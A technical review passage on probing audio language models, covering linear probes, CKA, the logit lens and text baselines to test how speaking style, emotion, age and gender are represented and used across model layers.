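A probe's accuracy on its training recordings is not evidence that vocal information is present, because a linear classifier in a space of 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of up to 4,097 recordings, including random labels. Testing on new recordings of the same people is better but still inflates accuracy. Koduru and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector along with a style classifier on its output, and reached 93.3% on a split that did not separate speakers. Their ordinary probe at the same point, without the retraining, reached 78.5% on a speaker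 absent from its training data. Retraining the projector accounts for part of the gap, but familiar voices probably helped too.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. One is chance, which is 14.3% for seven equally common styles. A stricter baseline is the same network with random weights, since even an untrained network preserves some information about loudness and pitch. Peng and Nuchged probed the projector output of three models for four emotions in VESUS. The probes reached accuracies of 69–72%, which were 28–35 points higher than with untrained networks, so even the untrained networks gave results above the 25% chance level.

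Another control is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still does better than guessing, something about the test recordings has leaked into training. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) ran this control at every layer of Google's Gemma-4-12B. They used the same recordings and splits for all layers, so differences between layers couldn't come from the sample. They gave the model no written prompt, because a prompt placed before the audio could alter the hidden states at the audio positions.

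### Comparing two styles with CKA

Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no classifier. It compares how a model arranges the same sentences in two different styles. Take $n$ sentences that a speaker has said both happily and sadly. Let $X$ be a matrix whose rows are the averaged hidden states of the happy versions, and $Y$ the same for the sad versions, in the same order. After subtracting the mean of each column from each matrix,

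$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the sentences form the same pattern in both styles, up to rotation and overall size, so that two sentences close together in the happy set are equally close in the sad set.

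CKA can be misleading because it can be close to 1 even when a model has kept information about style. Koduru and colleagues computed it for all 21 pairs of the seven Expresso styles in Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech. CKA stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 in all 32 layers of the encoder and ended at about 0.99. However, a linear probe identified the style with about 50% accuracy in the first layer, 83.5% in layer 24 and 81.6% in the last.

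Koduru and colleagues take this to mean that the representations are similar in geometry but still contain the style. A more specific reason may be that the CKA formula centres each matrix separately. Suppose that Whisper represents sentence $i$ as $c_i + u$ when it is happy and as $c_i + v$ when it is sad, where $c_i$ depends only on the sentence and $u$ and $v$ are constant. Subtracting the column means removes $u$ from one matrix and $v$ from the other, leaving $c_i - \bar c$ in both, so CKA is exactly 1 however far apart $u$ and $v$ are. A probe works on the vectors before this centring, so it can tell the styles apart along the direction $u - v$. CKA therefore cannot detect a constant shift, which is the simplest form a style feature could take.

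In the late encoder of Chroma-4B, a spoken-dialogue model that answers in a cloned voice, CKA between styles falls to 0.03–0.06, compared with 0.99 in Whisper. Yet probe accuracy is 85%, nearly the same as Whisper's. CKA can therefore show that a model rearranges its representations of sentences when the style changes, but not that it has lost the style.

### Speaking style in four models

Koduru and colleagues traced seven speaking styles (confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered) through Whisper-large-v2, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma-4B. They trained each probe on three of Expresso's four speakers, tested it on the fourth, and averaged the results over the four choices of test speaker.

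| Model | Best encoder layer | Projector | Language model: entry | Middle | Last layer | Names the tone correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 83.5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3% | 81.3% | 81.2% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 53.7% |
| Chroma-4B | 85.3% | – | 57.2% | 79.9% | 59.5% | 22.6% |

In all four encoders, accuracy started at about 47–55% and peaked at about 82–85% in the late layers, so training on transcripts had not removed the information about style.

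At Qwen2-Audio's projector, CKA dropped from about 0.95 to 0.60, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this from a linear layer, which multiplies each encoder vector by a matrix $W$. $W$ can stretch some directions far more than others, which changes the pattern that CKA measures. But if $W$ doesn't shrink any direction to zero, then for every probe $u$ on the encoder's vectors there is a probe $w$ with $W^\top w = u$ that gives the same scores after the projector. Qwen2.5-Omni's projector has several layers, so this argument doesn't guarantee that probe accuracy will be preserved, but it fell only a little there too.

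The language models differed more. In Qwen2-Audio, the style remained equally readable to the end, while in Qwen2.5-Omni it gradually became less readable. In Chroma, readability fell sharply at the entry to the backbone, recovered twelve layers later, and fell again.

Chroma's recovery is odd because a layer can only use information that earlier layers pass on, and the words in Expresso are largely the same across styles, so the backbone can't have inferred the style from the text. The style was probably already in the hidden states at the backbone's entry, either in a form that averaging over time concealed or at positions that the average left out. Koduru and colleagues tried a small nonlinear probe at 19 layers across the four models, and it never beat the linear one by more than 0.4 points, but it received the same averaged vectors. They also skipped the 36 layers of Chroma's "thinker"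 language model because they took its CKA of 0.98–1.0 as evidence of a complete collapse of style. Whisper has the same CKA and keeps the style, so a CKA that high doesn't show that the thinker's layers lost it.

To see what the models did with the style, Koduru and colleagues asked each one to describe the tone briefly and sorted the descriptions by keyword. The comparison with the probes is a little unfair, because the probes had learned Expresso's seven labels and the models had to match those labels in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it suggests that the model had picked up the low energy. But vocabulary can't explain all the errors, because the prompt gave "whispering" as an example of a tone and Qwen2-Audio still recognised only 1.2% of the whispered recordings, compared with 93.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

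Qwen2-Audio's leakage ratio of 0.977 shows that its answers followed the words rather than the voice. Normalised mutual information was 0.2335 between the named tone and the sentence, and only 0.0056 between the named tone and the style. For Qwen2.5-Omni the two values were 0.140 and 0.374. The ratio is biased towards 1. If every sentence occurred only once, for example, knowing the sentence would always determine the named tone, even in a model that listened only to the voice. Sorting the sentences into seven groups reduces this bias, and it matters most for Chroma, whose ratio falls from 0.844 to 0.318. Koduru and colleagues classify Chroma as driven by content. The lower ratio suggests that it follows the delivery more than the words, though seven groups may be too coarse to capture what the sentences mean.

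They attribute the difference between the two Qwen models to training, since Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech. This is plausible, but the models also have different projectors and language models, and Chroma produces speech without a comparable benefit.

To try to close the gap, Koduru and colleagues retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to read and content harder. The model's tone accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.0%, and the leakage ratio stayed at about 0.98. They conclude that a linear projector can't separate style from content. I'd be more cautious about that as a general claim, because the language model stayed frozen and the training included no language-modelling objective, so it was never trained to use the altered vectors.

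 That makes the failure weak evidence about linear projectors.

### Age, gender and emotion in two models

Yang and colleagues probed the 28 language-model layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio for the speaker's age group, gender and emotion. They used 100 recordings of synthetic voices for each category (child or adult, for example), averaged the hidden states over the audio positions, and repeated the sampling three times. In both models, accuracy was high in layers 0–6, dropped at layer 7, and kept falling until it was close to chance.

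A second set of probes, for the task requested in a spoken command, showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy was low in layers 0–6, jumped at layer 7, and declined from layer 15. Yang and colleagues infer that the early layers carry information about the voice and that layers 7–14 extract the meaning while suppressing that information.

They checked this with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. When a synthetic voice began a request with "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the hidden states for the two versions began to diverge at layer 7 and were least alike at layer 14. When a child's voice and an adult's voice made the same request without stating an age, the hidden states became more alike over those layers. The models processed the request differently when an age was stated, but apparently not when the age could only be heard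 in the voice.

The practical concern was child safety. Yang and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of seven situations: electricity, kitchens, heights, fire, pets, medicine and chemicals. In one, the speaker asks how to fix a broken lamp. The wording doesn't reveal the speaker's age. Eleven synthetic child voices spoke the 70 requests.

To make the models adapt their answers to the speaker, they fine-tuned layers 0–14 and left the encoder and the later layers alone. The training set had 9,000 synthetic recordings, made from 4,500 texts that two contrasting voices each spoke, with target answers from GPT-4.1. During training, an extra classifier had to recognise the relevant vocal property from the averaged hidden states of layer 14. The full objective was

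$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + 0.5\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cate}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}),$$

where the first term rewards the target answer, the second rewards recognising whether age, gender or emotion matters for the request, and the third rewards recognising its value, such as "child". They discarded the classifier after training.

GPT-4.1 then scored each answer 1 if it suited the speaker, 0 if it was general, and −1 if it suited the wrong kind of speaker. The table shows the average scores.

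| Layers trained | Qwen2.5-Omni: age | Gender | Emotion | Kimi-Audio: age | Gender | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.015 | −0.005 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 0–14, with classifier | 0.945 | 0.965 | 0.503 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.625 |
| 0–14 | 0.960 | 0.945 | 0.460 | 0.915 | 0.970 | 0.623 |
| All (0–27) | 0.915 | 0.955 | 0.393 | 0.890 | 0.950 | 0.623 |
| 15–27 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
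| 20–27 | 0.575 | 0.590 | −0.080 | −0.040 | −0.045 | −0.240 |

Qwen2.5-Omni now adapted 68 of its 70 answers to the child-safety requests, up from five, and Kimi-Audio adapted 69, up from three, although the training set contained no such requests. Scores on VoiceBench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by only about one point. But the child voices appear to be the same 11 used in training, so some of the gain may depend on those voices. When Yang and colleagues tested gender with voices from a synthesiser new to the models, the share of suitable answers fell from 96.5% to 92.0% for Qwen2.5-Omni and to 68.5% for Kimi-Audio.

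The last two rows of the table also bear on the probe results. A model that ignored the voice would answer a child and an adult the same way, so its failures with one would roughly cancel its successes with the other. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.745 on age when training changed only layers 15–27, so the unchanged layer 14 must still have carried information about age. The score of 0.575 for layers 20–27 suggests that some of this information survived as far as layer 19. Training only the late layers achieved nothing for Kimi-Audio, or for emotion in either model, which fits the falling probe curves better.

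### Why the results for Qwen2.5-Omni disagree

At the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, one probe still identifies the speaking style in 73.6% of cases, while other probes barely distinguish a child from an adult.

| | Koduru and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Seven speaking styles | Age group, gender, six emotions |
| Voices | Four human speakers | Synthetic, 13 to 22 per property |
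| Recordings | Thousands | 100 per category |
| Words | The same sentences across styles | Varied requests, sampled at random |
| Speakers held out | Yes | None described |
| Rescaling of coordinates | Yes | None described |
| Pooling | Average over audio positions | Average over audio positions |
| Last layer | 73.6% (chance 14.3%) | Near chance |

Pooling can't be the cause, because both used the same average. The speaker split can't be the direct cause either, because testing on familiar voices should have raised Yang and colleagues' accuracies.

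The choice of property may account for some of the difference. Whispering and laughing are acoustically extreme, and only happiness and sadness appear in both lists. The layers at which a property is readable also vary by property. In Gemma-4-12B, Rahul and colleagues could identify which of the known speakers was talking with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6 but no better than chance at the last layer, while gender remained almost perfectly readable throughout. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that gender, age and accent are most readable at three different depths of a Whisper encoder, and in a different order in another encoder, HuBERT. But the Gemma result makes it more surprising that gender disappears from Qwen2.5-Omni.

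Emotion and synthetic speech don't seem to be enough either. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) probed Kimi-Audio for five emotions in synthetic speech that imitated actors from CREMA-D. They trained on 65,534 clips and tested on the voices of 14 other actors, again averaging over time. Accuracy fell from 76.3% in the first language-model layer to 67.5% in the last. Always guessing the most common emotion would give about 25%. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy fell further, from 72.5% to 58.7%, though Koduru and colleagues had found style equally readable throughout that model.

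*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) found a similar pattern in real speech, using recordings of people reading neutral sentences during an experiment in which many held a hand in ice-cold water. Signs of pain were harder to read from deeper layers of both Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. But in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a linear readout still explained about half of the variation in pitch level for speakers held out from training. Pitch differs a great deal between men and women and between children and adults. If the readout reflects differences between speakers, and not just changes within one person's voice, a probe at the same depth should predict gender and age better than chance.

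The most plausible remaining explanation is the small number of recordings. With 200 recordings and several thousand dimensions, a probe for age can fit its training data in many ways, most of which fail on new recordings. In early layers, the voice may account for much of the variation between hidden states, so a probe can detect it even from a small sample. In later layers, where differences in meaning dominate, a probe may need far more examples to find the same information. Varied requests would make this harder, whereas Expresso's repeated sentences help a probe ignore the words.

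Nobody appears to have tested this. Two easy first steps would be to retrain the style probe on 100 recordings per style and to train the age probe on several thousand recordings. Until then, the evidence supports a gradual and uneven decline more than a near-total loss after layer 7.

### What averaging over time discards

Averaging hidden states across positions discards their order. Suppose the pitch at three successive positions is 180, 200 and 220 Hz in a question, and 220, 200 and 180 Hz in a statement. If each hidden state encoded only the pitch at its own position, both recordings would have the same average, and no probe on that average could tell them apart. A later layer may compute that the pitch is rising and store this at each position, in which case the average preserves it. A probe on averaged states therefore tests for information encoded at individual positions and can miss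 information carried only by their order.

Averaging also dilutes short events. A half-second laugh in a three-second recording affects about 12 of Qwen2-Audio's 75 positions, so it contributes about a sixth of the average. Averaging discards the number of positions, which reflects how slowly the person spoke, unless the model has encoded it elsewhere.

Li and colleagues kept more of this information when they tried to recover acoustic measurements from the hidden states. They used the average and standard deviation over time, as well as the average and standard deviation of the change from one position to the next. In the example above, the average change is +20 for the question and −20 for the statement. Even so, pitch variability and voice quality were hard to recover at every layer they tested.

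A small recurrent network that processes the hidden states in order distinguished pain from no pain with 74.1% accuracy at the first block of Qwen2.5-Omni's encoder, compared with 68.8% for a linear probe on their average. The recurrent network gave no advantage with three levels of pain, so keeping the order doesn't consistently help.

Reading a single position is no more reliable, because the information may be at other positions. In the first language-model layer of Qwen2-Audio, Chen and colleagues identified emotion with 72.5% accuracy from the average across positions. Accuracy was 24.6%, no better than guessing, from the last position, which the emotion information hadn't yet reached.

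### Why a probe finds neither the feature nor its use

A successful probe's weights may not be the model's anger feature, because a probe can give large weights to neurons that contain no information about anger. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is $h_1 = a + c$, where $a$ is the anger in the voice and $c$ depends on the words, and another is $h_2 = c$. The best linear readout of anger is $h_1 - h_2 = a$, which gives both coordinates weights of the same size, although $h_2$ contains no information about anger. Ranking neurons by weight would put $h_2$ among the most important anger neurons, but changing it would alter how the model processes the words.

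The probe also learns whatever separates the recordings. If the angry recordings are louder, it can classify them using a direction for loudness instead of anger, and high accuracy won't show which one it used. The probing results therefore don't resolve Faisal and colleagues' complaint about latent features.

A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe can read. Probes can read style slightly better from Qwen2-Audio's last layer than from Qwen2.5-Omni's, yet Qwen2-Audio names the style far less often. Li and colleagues played models pairs of clips with exaggerated differences in pitch. Human listeners always picked the higher clip. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 60% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing, even though its last layers contain pitch information.

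In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) could read the speaker's gender from Qwen2-Audio with 100% accuracy from encoder layer 13 to the projector. But they estimated that when a written claim contradicted the voice, the text influenced the answer about 18 times as much as the audio did.

Erasing the information a probe detects can show whether the model uses it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) pairs probes with LEACE, a method that removes the directions from which a linear classifier could predict a chosen property. It erases these directions at all the probed layers during every pass, so that the model can't recover the property from an intact layer. If performance collapses, the model was relying on those directions. That experiment erased information about the words, and the same test for tone would need a task on which the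 model already uses the voice.

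## Testing whether the answer uses the voice: the logit lens and text baselines

A linear probe learns its own way to decode a hidden state, which may differ from how the model uses that state. The logit lens avoids this problem by decoding the state with the model's own output layer, so it needs no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 for GPT text models.

The logit lens shows which answer a hidden state makes most likely, but not whether that answer comes from the voice or the words. To separate the two, researchers compare the model's answers to a recording with its answers to a transcript of the same speech.

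### Reading a hidden state as words

Suppose a model receives an angry "I'm fine", followed by the typed question "Does the speaker sound angry or neutral? Answer in one word:". The lens works as follows:

1. Run the model and save the hidden state $h^{\ell}$ at the answer position after some layer $\ell$, for example layer 20.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model normally applies after its last layer, so that the vector has the scale the output layer expects.
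3. Multiply the result by the output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score.
4. Convert the scores into probabilities, or compare only the scores of the words of interest.
5. Repeat for every layer and for many recordings.

In symbols,

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{\ell})\big).$$

If "angry" scores 7 and "neutral" scores 5 (invented numbers), the difference of 2 makes "angry" about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as "neutral". The next step is to check whether this difference is larger for angry recordings than for neutral recordings of the same words.

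The logit lens works because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so late hidden states are close to the form the output layer reads, while early ones usually aren't. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that in Kimi-Audio, the lens's top three tokens never included the model's eventual answer before layer 19. The match rate rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%.

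An answer can take several forms, such as "angry" and "Angry", which are separate tokens. Peng and Nuchged therefore combined the scores of several tokens for each category. Their tokens for questions included "asking" and the question mark.

### Properties without a word

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) points out that the lens reveals only information aligned with the output layer. This seriously limits its use for studying voices. "Angry" is a likely answer to a question about tone, so its score may rise before the model answers. But a breathy onset, in which air escapes before the vocal folds start to vibrate, has no common one-word name. A model could use it to recognise sadness without raising the score of any word that describes it.

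Even emotion can be represented with almost no words that name it. *Is Text All You Need?* (2026) studies a bridge between Whisper and a language model that represents speech by selecting tokens from the vocabulary. A classifier given only the counts of 1,000 common tokens in each recording identified the emotion with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most common emotion. Only 0.08% of the selections contained a word naming an emotion, so searching them for "angry" would have missed nearly all of this information.

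At the audio positions, the lens mostly picks up the words being spoken. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* measured the share of tokens decoded there that appeared in the transcript. For Ultravox, a speech model built on Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 34% at layer 31. For Qwen2-Audio, it peaked at 23%.

The paper then tested a separate copy of Llama on the text decoded from Ultravox. On news topics, the copy's answers agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's. On emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, the copy was right in 22.4% of cases and Ultravox in 42.1%. The paper attributes this gap to vocal cues that text can't contain. However, the copy also scored only 51.3% at judging whether sentences were positive or negative, against 84.2% for Ultravox. The words should be enough for that task, so the decoded text may simply have been too garbled.

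Words for emotion can also appear when they are in neither the question nor the answer. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reads words from the middle layers of Qwen3-Omni as it processes a recording. Words for the sound's source, the speaker's role or the speaker's emotion appeared when the model received the recording, but not when it received a caption of it that the model had written and that did not mention emotion. This comparison makes it less likely that the words came from the prompt.

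### Voice attributes across layers

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio. They used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender, the language, the speaker's emotion and the animal making the sound. Each prompt stopped just before the answer, as in "The speaker's emotion is", and they applied the lens to the hidden state at "is". A layer's information score $I^{\ell}$ is the share of recordings for which the lens ranks the correct label above the others.

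Scores generally rose with depth, but with sharp drops and recoveries. The score tended to keep rising for recordings that a model ultimately labelled correctly, while for the others it peaked partway through and then fell. Yang, Ho and colleagues conclude that later layers can degrade information that earlier layers encoded well.

Part of this pattern follows from dividing the recordings by whether the model answered correctly. At the last layer the lens gives the model's actual answer, so the score must end at 100% for the correctly answered recordings and 0% for the others. Even if the lens gave random answers among five emotions at an earlier layer, it would score about 20% on the incorrectly answered recordings, and the curve would still fall to 0%. Only a peak well above chance is evidence that an earlier layer represented the correct emotion and later layers didn't preserve it.

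They also estimated the depth at which each model settles an attribute. With $|Y|$ possible labels, a layer's contribution is the amount by which its score exceeds chance by more than a fifth:

$$s^{\ell} = \max\!\left(0,\ I^{\ell} - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right), \qquad \ell^{*} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}\,\ell}{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}}.$$

The critical layer $\ell^{*}$ is thus an average layer number, weighted by contribution. The table gives it together with the model's accuracy.

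| Attribute | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 labels) | 23.9; 85.0% | 25.6; 67.5% | 24.4; 86.2% |
| Language (8) | 26.2; 91.5% | 28.0; 88.7% | 28.6; 90.5% |
| Animal (9) | 27.5; 18.7% | 29.0; 68.2% | 28.2; 88.8% |
| Emotion (5) | 28.8; 33.5% | 30.9; 43.2% | 29.9; 64.4% |

Emotion came last in all three models. In DeSTA2, attributes with earlier critical layers were identified more accurately (correlation −0.75), but in the two Qwen models the correlation was significant only when gender was excluded. Yang, Ho and colleagues suggest that when a model settles an attribute early, it has more layers left to refine it. The evidence for this is thin, since each correlation rests on four attributes and three prompt formats. The accuracies also aren't directly comparable across attributes, because random guessing gets 50% on gender and 11% on animals.

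Comparing positions is more useful for choosing which position to examine. Scores were usually lower at the word "emotion" than at "is", one position later. Preventing the position of "is" from drawing on the audio usually lowered both scores and accuracy. The model had not gathered enough information at the earlier text positions and still needed the audio when answering.

Yang, Ho and colleagues also tried to restore information lost in later layers. On 100 recordings they found the layer $\bar\ell$ with the highest score among wrongly answered cases. For 400 other recordings, they added that layer's state to the state five layers deeper:

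$$h^{\bar\ell+5} \leftarrow h^{\bar\ell+5} + \lambda h^{\bar\ell}.$$

DeSTA2's accuracy rose by 16.3% in relative terms at $\lambda = 1.25$, and choosing $\bar\ell$ this way worked better than choosing it at random. But the test used animal sounds, on which DeSTA2 averaged under 19%, so the gain was probably about three percentage points. This $\lambda$ was also the best of several values tried on the same 400 recordings. There is no evidence yet that the method helps with tone of voice.

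### The lens in speech recognisers

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on Whisper and Qwen2-Audio while the models transcribed 600 utterances in six languages. In both models, the probability of the token the model eventually chose stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply.

An encoder has no output vocabulary, so the ordinary logit lens doesn't work on it. Glazer and colleagues instead used an "encoder lens", which skips the encoder's remaining layers and passes the intermediate vectors to the decoder after the usual final normalisation. With vectors from layers up to 22, Whisper mostly produced nothing or isolated punctuation. Some layers between 20 and 27 gave fluent sentences that started correctly and then diverged from the recording. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go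 to the bathroom". Later layers often produced repetitions, and accurate transcripts appeared only in the last two layers.

With the encoder lens, intermediate layers of Qwen2-Audio produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, including Spanish and Chinese ones. It is one of the two sentences in the emotion corpus RAVDESS, which suggests that Qwen2-Audio memorised it in training. RAVDESS is therefore a poor choice for testing that model. The result also shows that the output of an encoder lens can reflect how the decoder responds to unfamiliar vectors rather than what those vectors contain.

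The vectors held information about the voice that never appeared in this text. A linear probe at layer 25 of the encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy. Qwen2-Audio, which uses the same encoder, was right 87.8% of the time when Glazer and colleagues asked it directly.

They also tested what happens when sound and context disagree, using synthetic speech with phrases such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit better. Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 cases, and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. If context can override a clearly different consonant, it can probably override a tone of voice too, which is another reason to test models on the words alone.

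### Three points at which a vocal cue can fail

Peng and Nuchged combined probes, the logit lens and a text comparison to find where a vocal cue stops influencing the answer. The possible results are the three failures described earlier: the cue is not perceived (the encoder or projector loses it), misread (the language model represents the wrong category) or underused (the language model represents the right category, but the answer reflects it too little).

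Three of the four models, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, have encoders based on Whisper. The fourth, Phi-4-multimodal, has a conformer encoder, which combines Transformer layers with convolutions. The tasks were to tell questions from statements in the IViE corpus, and to tell happy, sad, angry and neutral speech apart in CREMA-D and VESUS. Eleven combinations of model and corpus remained after excluding DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D, which was in its training data.

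Probes at the projector output tested perception. The three models with Whisper-style encoders preserved both question and emotion cues. Probes on these models distinguished questions from statements with 71–81% accuracy, 19–26 points above the same networks with random weights. Phi-4 did equally well on questions (79%) but not on emotion. On CREMA-D, its probe accuracy peaked at 84% inside the encoder and fell to 54% at the projector, six points below the random network. On VESUS, its accuracy at the projector was 42%, about the same as the random network.

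To test interpretation, Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens at the answer position and chose the layer where it worked best. They measured its success with AUC, which for two categories is the probability that a randomly chosen question gets a higher "question" score than a randomly chosen statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For four emotions, they averaged the AUC of each emotion against the rest. The AUC was at least 0.81 in eight combinations of model and corpus. The exceptions were Phi-4 on the two emotion corpora (0.61 and 0.56) and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS (0.63).

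They also measured how much information a linear probe could extract from the hidden state at the same layer. If $Y$ is the category and $\mathcal V$ is the set of allowed probes, this usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid h),$$

the uncertainty about the category before seeing the hidden state minus the uncertainty left afterwards. The maximum is 1 bit for questions and statements, and 2 bits for four equally common emotions.

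A readout can have a high AUC but provide few bits of information. Suppose it gives every question a 0.55 probability of being a question and every statement a 0.45 probability. Every question scores higher than every statement, so the AUC is 1. But the correct category always gets a probability of 0.55, compared with 0.50 without any information, a gain of only $\log_2(0.55/0.50) \approx 0.14$ bits.

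### Transcript, recording and written cue

To measure use, Peng and Nuchged gave each model three versions of the same item. The baseline was the transcript without any cue to the delivery. The second version was the recording. The reference was the transcript with the answer written in, such as "The speaker says (with anger):" followed by the words. For intonation, the score was recall, the share of questions that the model called questions. For emotion, it was the average recall over the four categories. They then computed

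$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}.$$

Suppose a model recognises 20% of questions from the transcript, 45% from the recording and 95% with the written cue. Its recovery is $(0.45-0.20)/(0.95-0.20) = 0.25/0.75$, or 33%. The recording raised the score a third as much as the written cue did.

The table shows recovery and Peng and Nuchged's verdict for each combination.

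| Model | IViE (question or statement) | CREMA-D (emotion) | VESUS (emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30%, underused | 92%, close to the reference | 43%, underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | Excluded | 59%, underused |

Seven of the eleven combinations were classified as underuse. The most extreme was DeSTA2.5-Audio on intonation. A linear probe perfectly separated its hidden states for questions and statements, giving the full 1 bit, but the model answered "statement" for every recording.

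That perfect separation may come from punctuation in a transcript. DeSTA2, the model's predecessor, receives a transcript along with the audio. If DeSTA2.5-Audio does too, Whisper's question marks could show which recordings are questions. The model would then be ignoring a written question mark rather than just a rising pitch.

### How firm the verdicts are

For the other three models, the intonation verdicts are weaker than they appear in the table. Their lens AUC was 0.81–0.83, but the probes recovered only 0.23–0.41 bits of intonation information out of 1, with wide margins of error (0.23 ± 0.28 for Audio-Flamingo-3). The true amount may be higher, because IViE provided only 430 recordings, which is few for a probe with thousands of dimensions. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that these verdicts depend on the AUC and that the intonation cue is less readable than emotion.

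Recall on questions alone is also hard to interpret, because a model can raise it by answering "question" more often, whatever the intonation. Reporting how often each model calls a statement a question would help to separate sensitivity to intonation from a bias towards one answer. The results also seem to depend on the prompt or scoring method. In a later test with five prompts, scored by which answer token the unedited model favoured, Phi-4 recognised 1.5% of questions, which is consistent with a recovery of 31% only if the written cue also failed almost completely.

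The conclusion that Phi-4 does not perceive emotion is too strong for CREMA-D. The model's hidden state at the answer position contained 0.93 bits of information about the emotion. Because the sentences were matched, that information can only have come from the sound, through the projector. The projector probe may have missed some of it by averaging over time. Phi-4 probably weakens the emotional cue without removing it.

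The same case shows that the lens can miss information that a probe finds, since Phi-4's AUC on CREMA-D was only 0.61. A low AUC is therefore weak evidence of misreading. To show that Qwen2.5-Omni misreads emotion in VESUS, a researcher would need evidence that it consistently represents a particular wrong emotion, not just a weak score for the right one.

The reference also isn't a true ceiling for listening, because a model that reads "(with anger)" can copy the answer, whereas an actor's anger may be ambiguous even to a person. A recovery of 43% on VESUS therefore doesn't mean the model fails to use 57% of what it could hear. Human listeners' accuracy on the same recordings would be a fairer reference.

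Audio-Flamingo-3's results on VESUS, though, suggest that it underuses the voice, and this evidence doesn't depend on the written cue. Its hidden state held 1.55 of 2 bits about the emotion, so a probe typically gave the correct emotion a probability of about $2^{-0.45} \approx 73\%$. The model's own average recall was 57%. Some of this gap may arise because the probe learned how VESUS labels emotions and the model did not, as in the comparison by Koduru and colleagues. When Peng and Nuchged edited the hidden states directly, the answers shifted in the predicted direction, so the signal can at least influence the output.

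### Written measurements instead of written answers

Li and colleagues used a reference that doesn't name the answer. All seven models they tested performed at chance (48–50%) when telling pain from no pain in the neutral sentences from the ice-water experiment. The same models scored 89–99.7% when the speakers stated their pain rating aloud.

They then wrote acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness into the prompt, with an explanation of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two recordings of the same sentence and speaker was more likely to express pain. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% with the recordings alone to 82.2% with the measurements added. It reached 89.4% with the measurements alone, so the model could reason from the cues once they were text, and adding the recordings made its answers worse. The measurements helped much less outside such comparisons, so the result doesn't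 show that they would help with every question about a voice.

Their results also show how much a preference for one answer can distort a score. In these comparisons, OpenAI's gpt-realtime chose the second recording all 208 times when it wasn't given the written measurements. On single recordings without pain, it answered "pain" 85.0% of the time, compared with 6.3% when it received only the transcript. The audio strongly affected the answer without making it more accurate, so a change from the text baseline does not by itself show that a model understands the voice.

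### Better text baselines

*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) measures how well models do with only the question and answer options, omitting the audio rather than replacing it with silence, which can itself affect the answer. This baseline identifies questions that a model can guess, but it removes the spoken words along with the voice, so any improvement when the audio is included could come from either.

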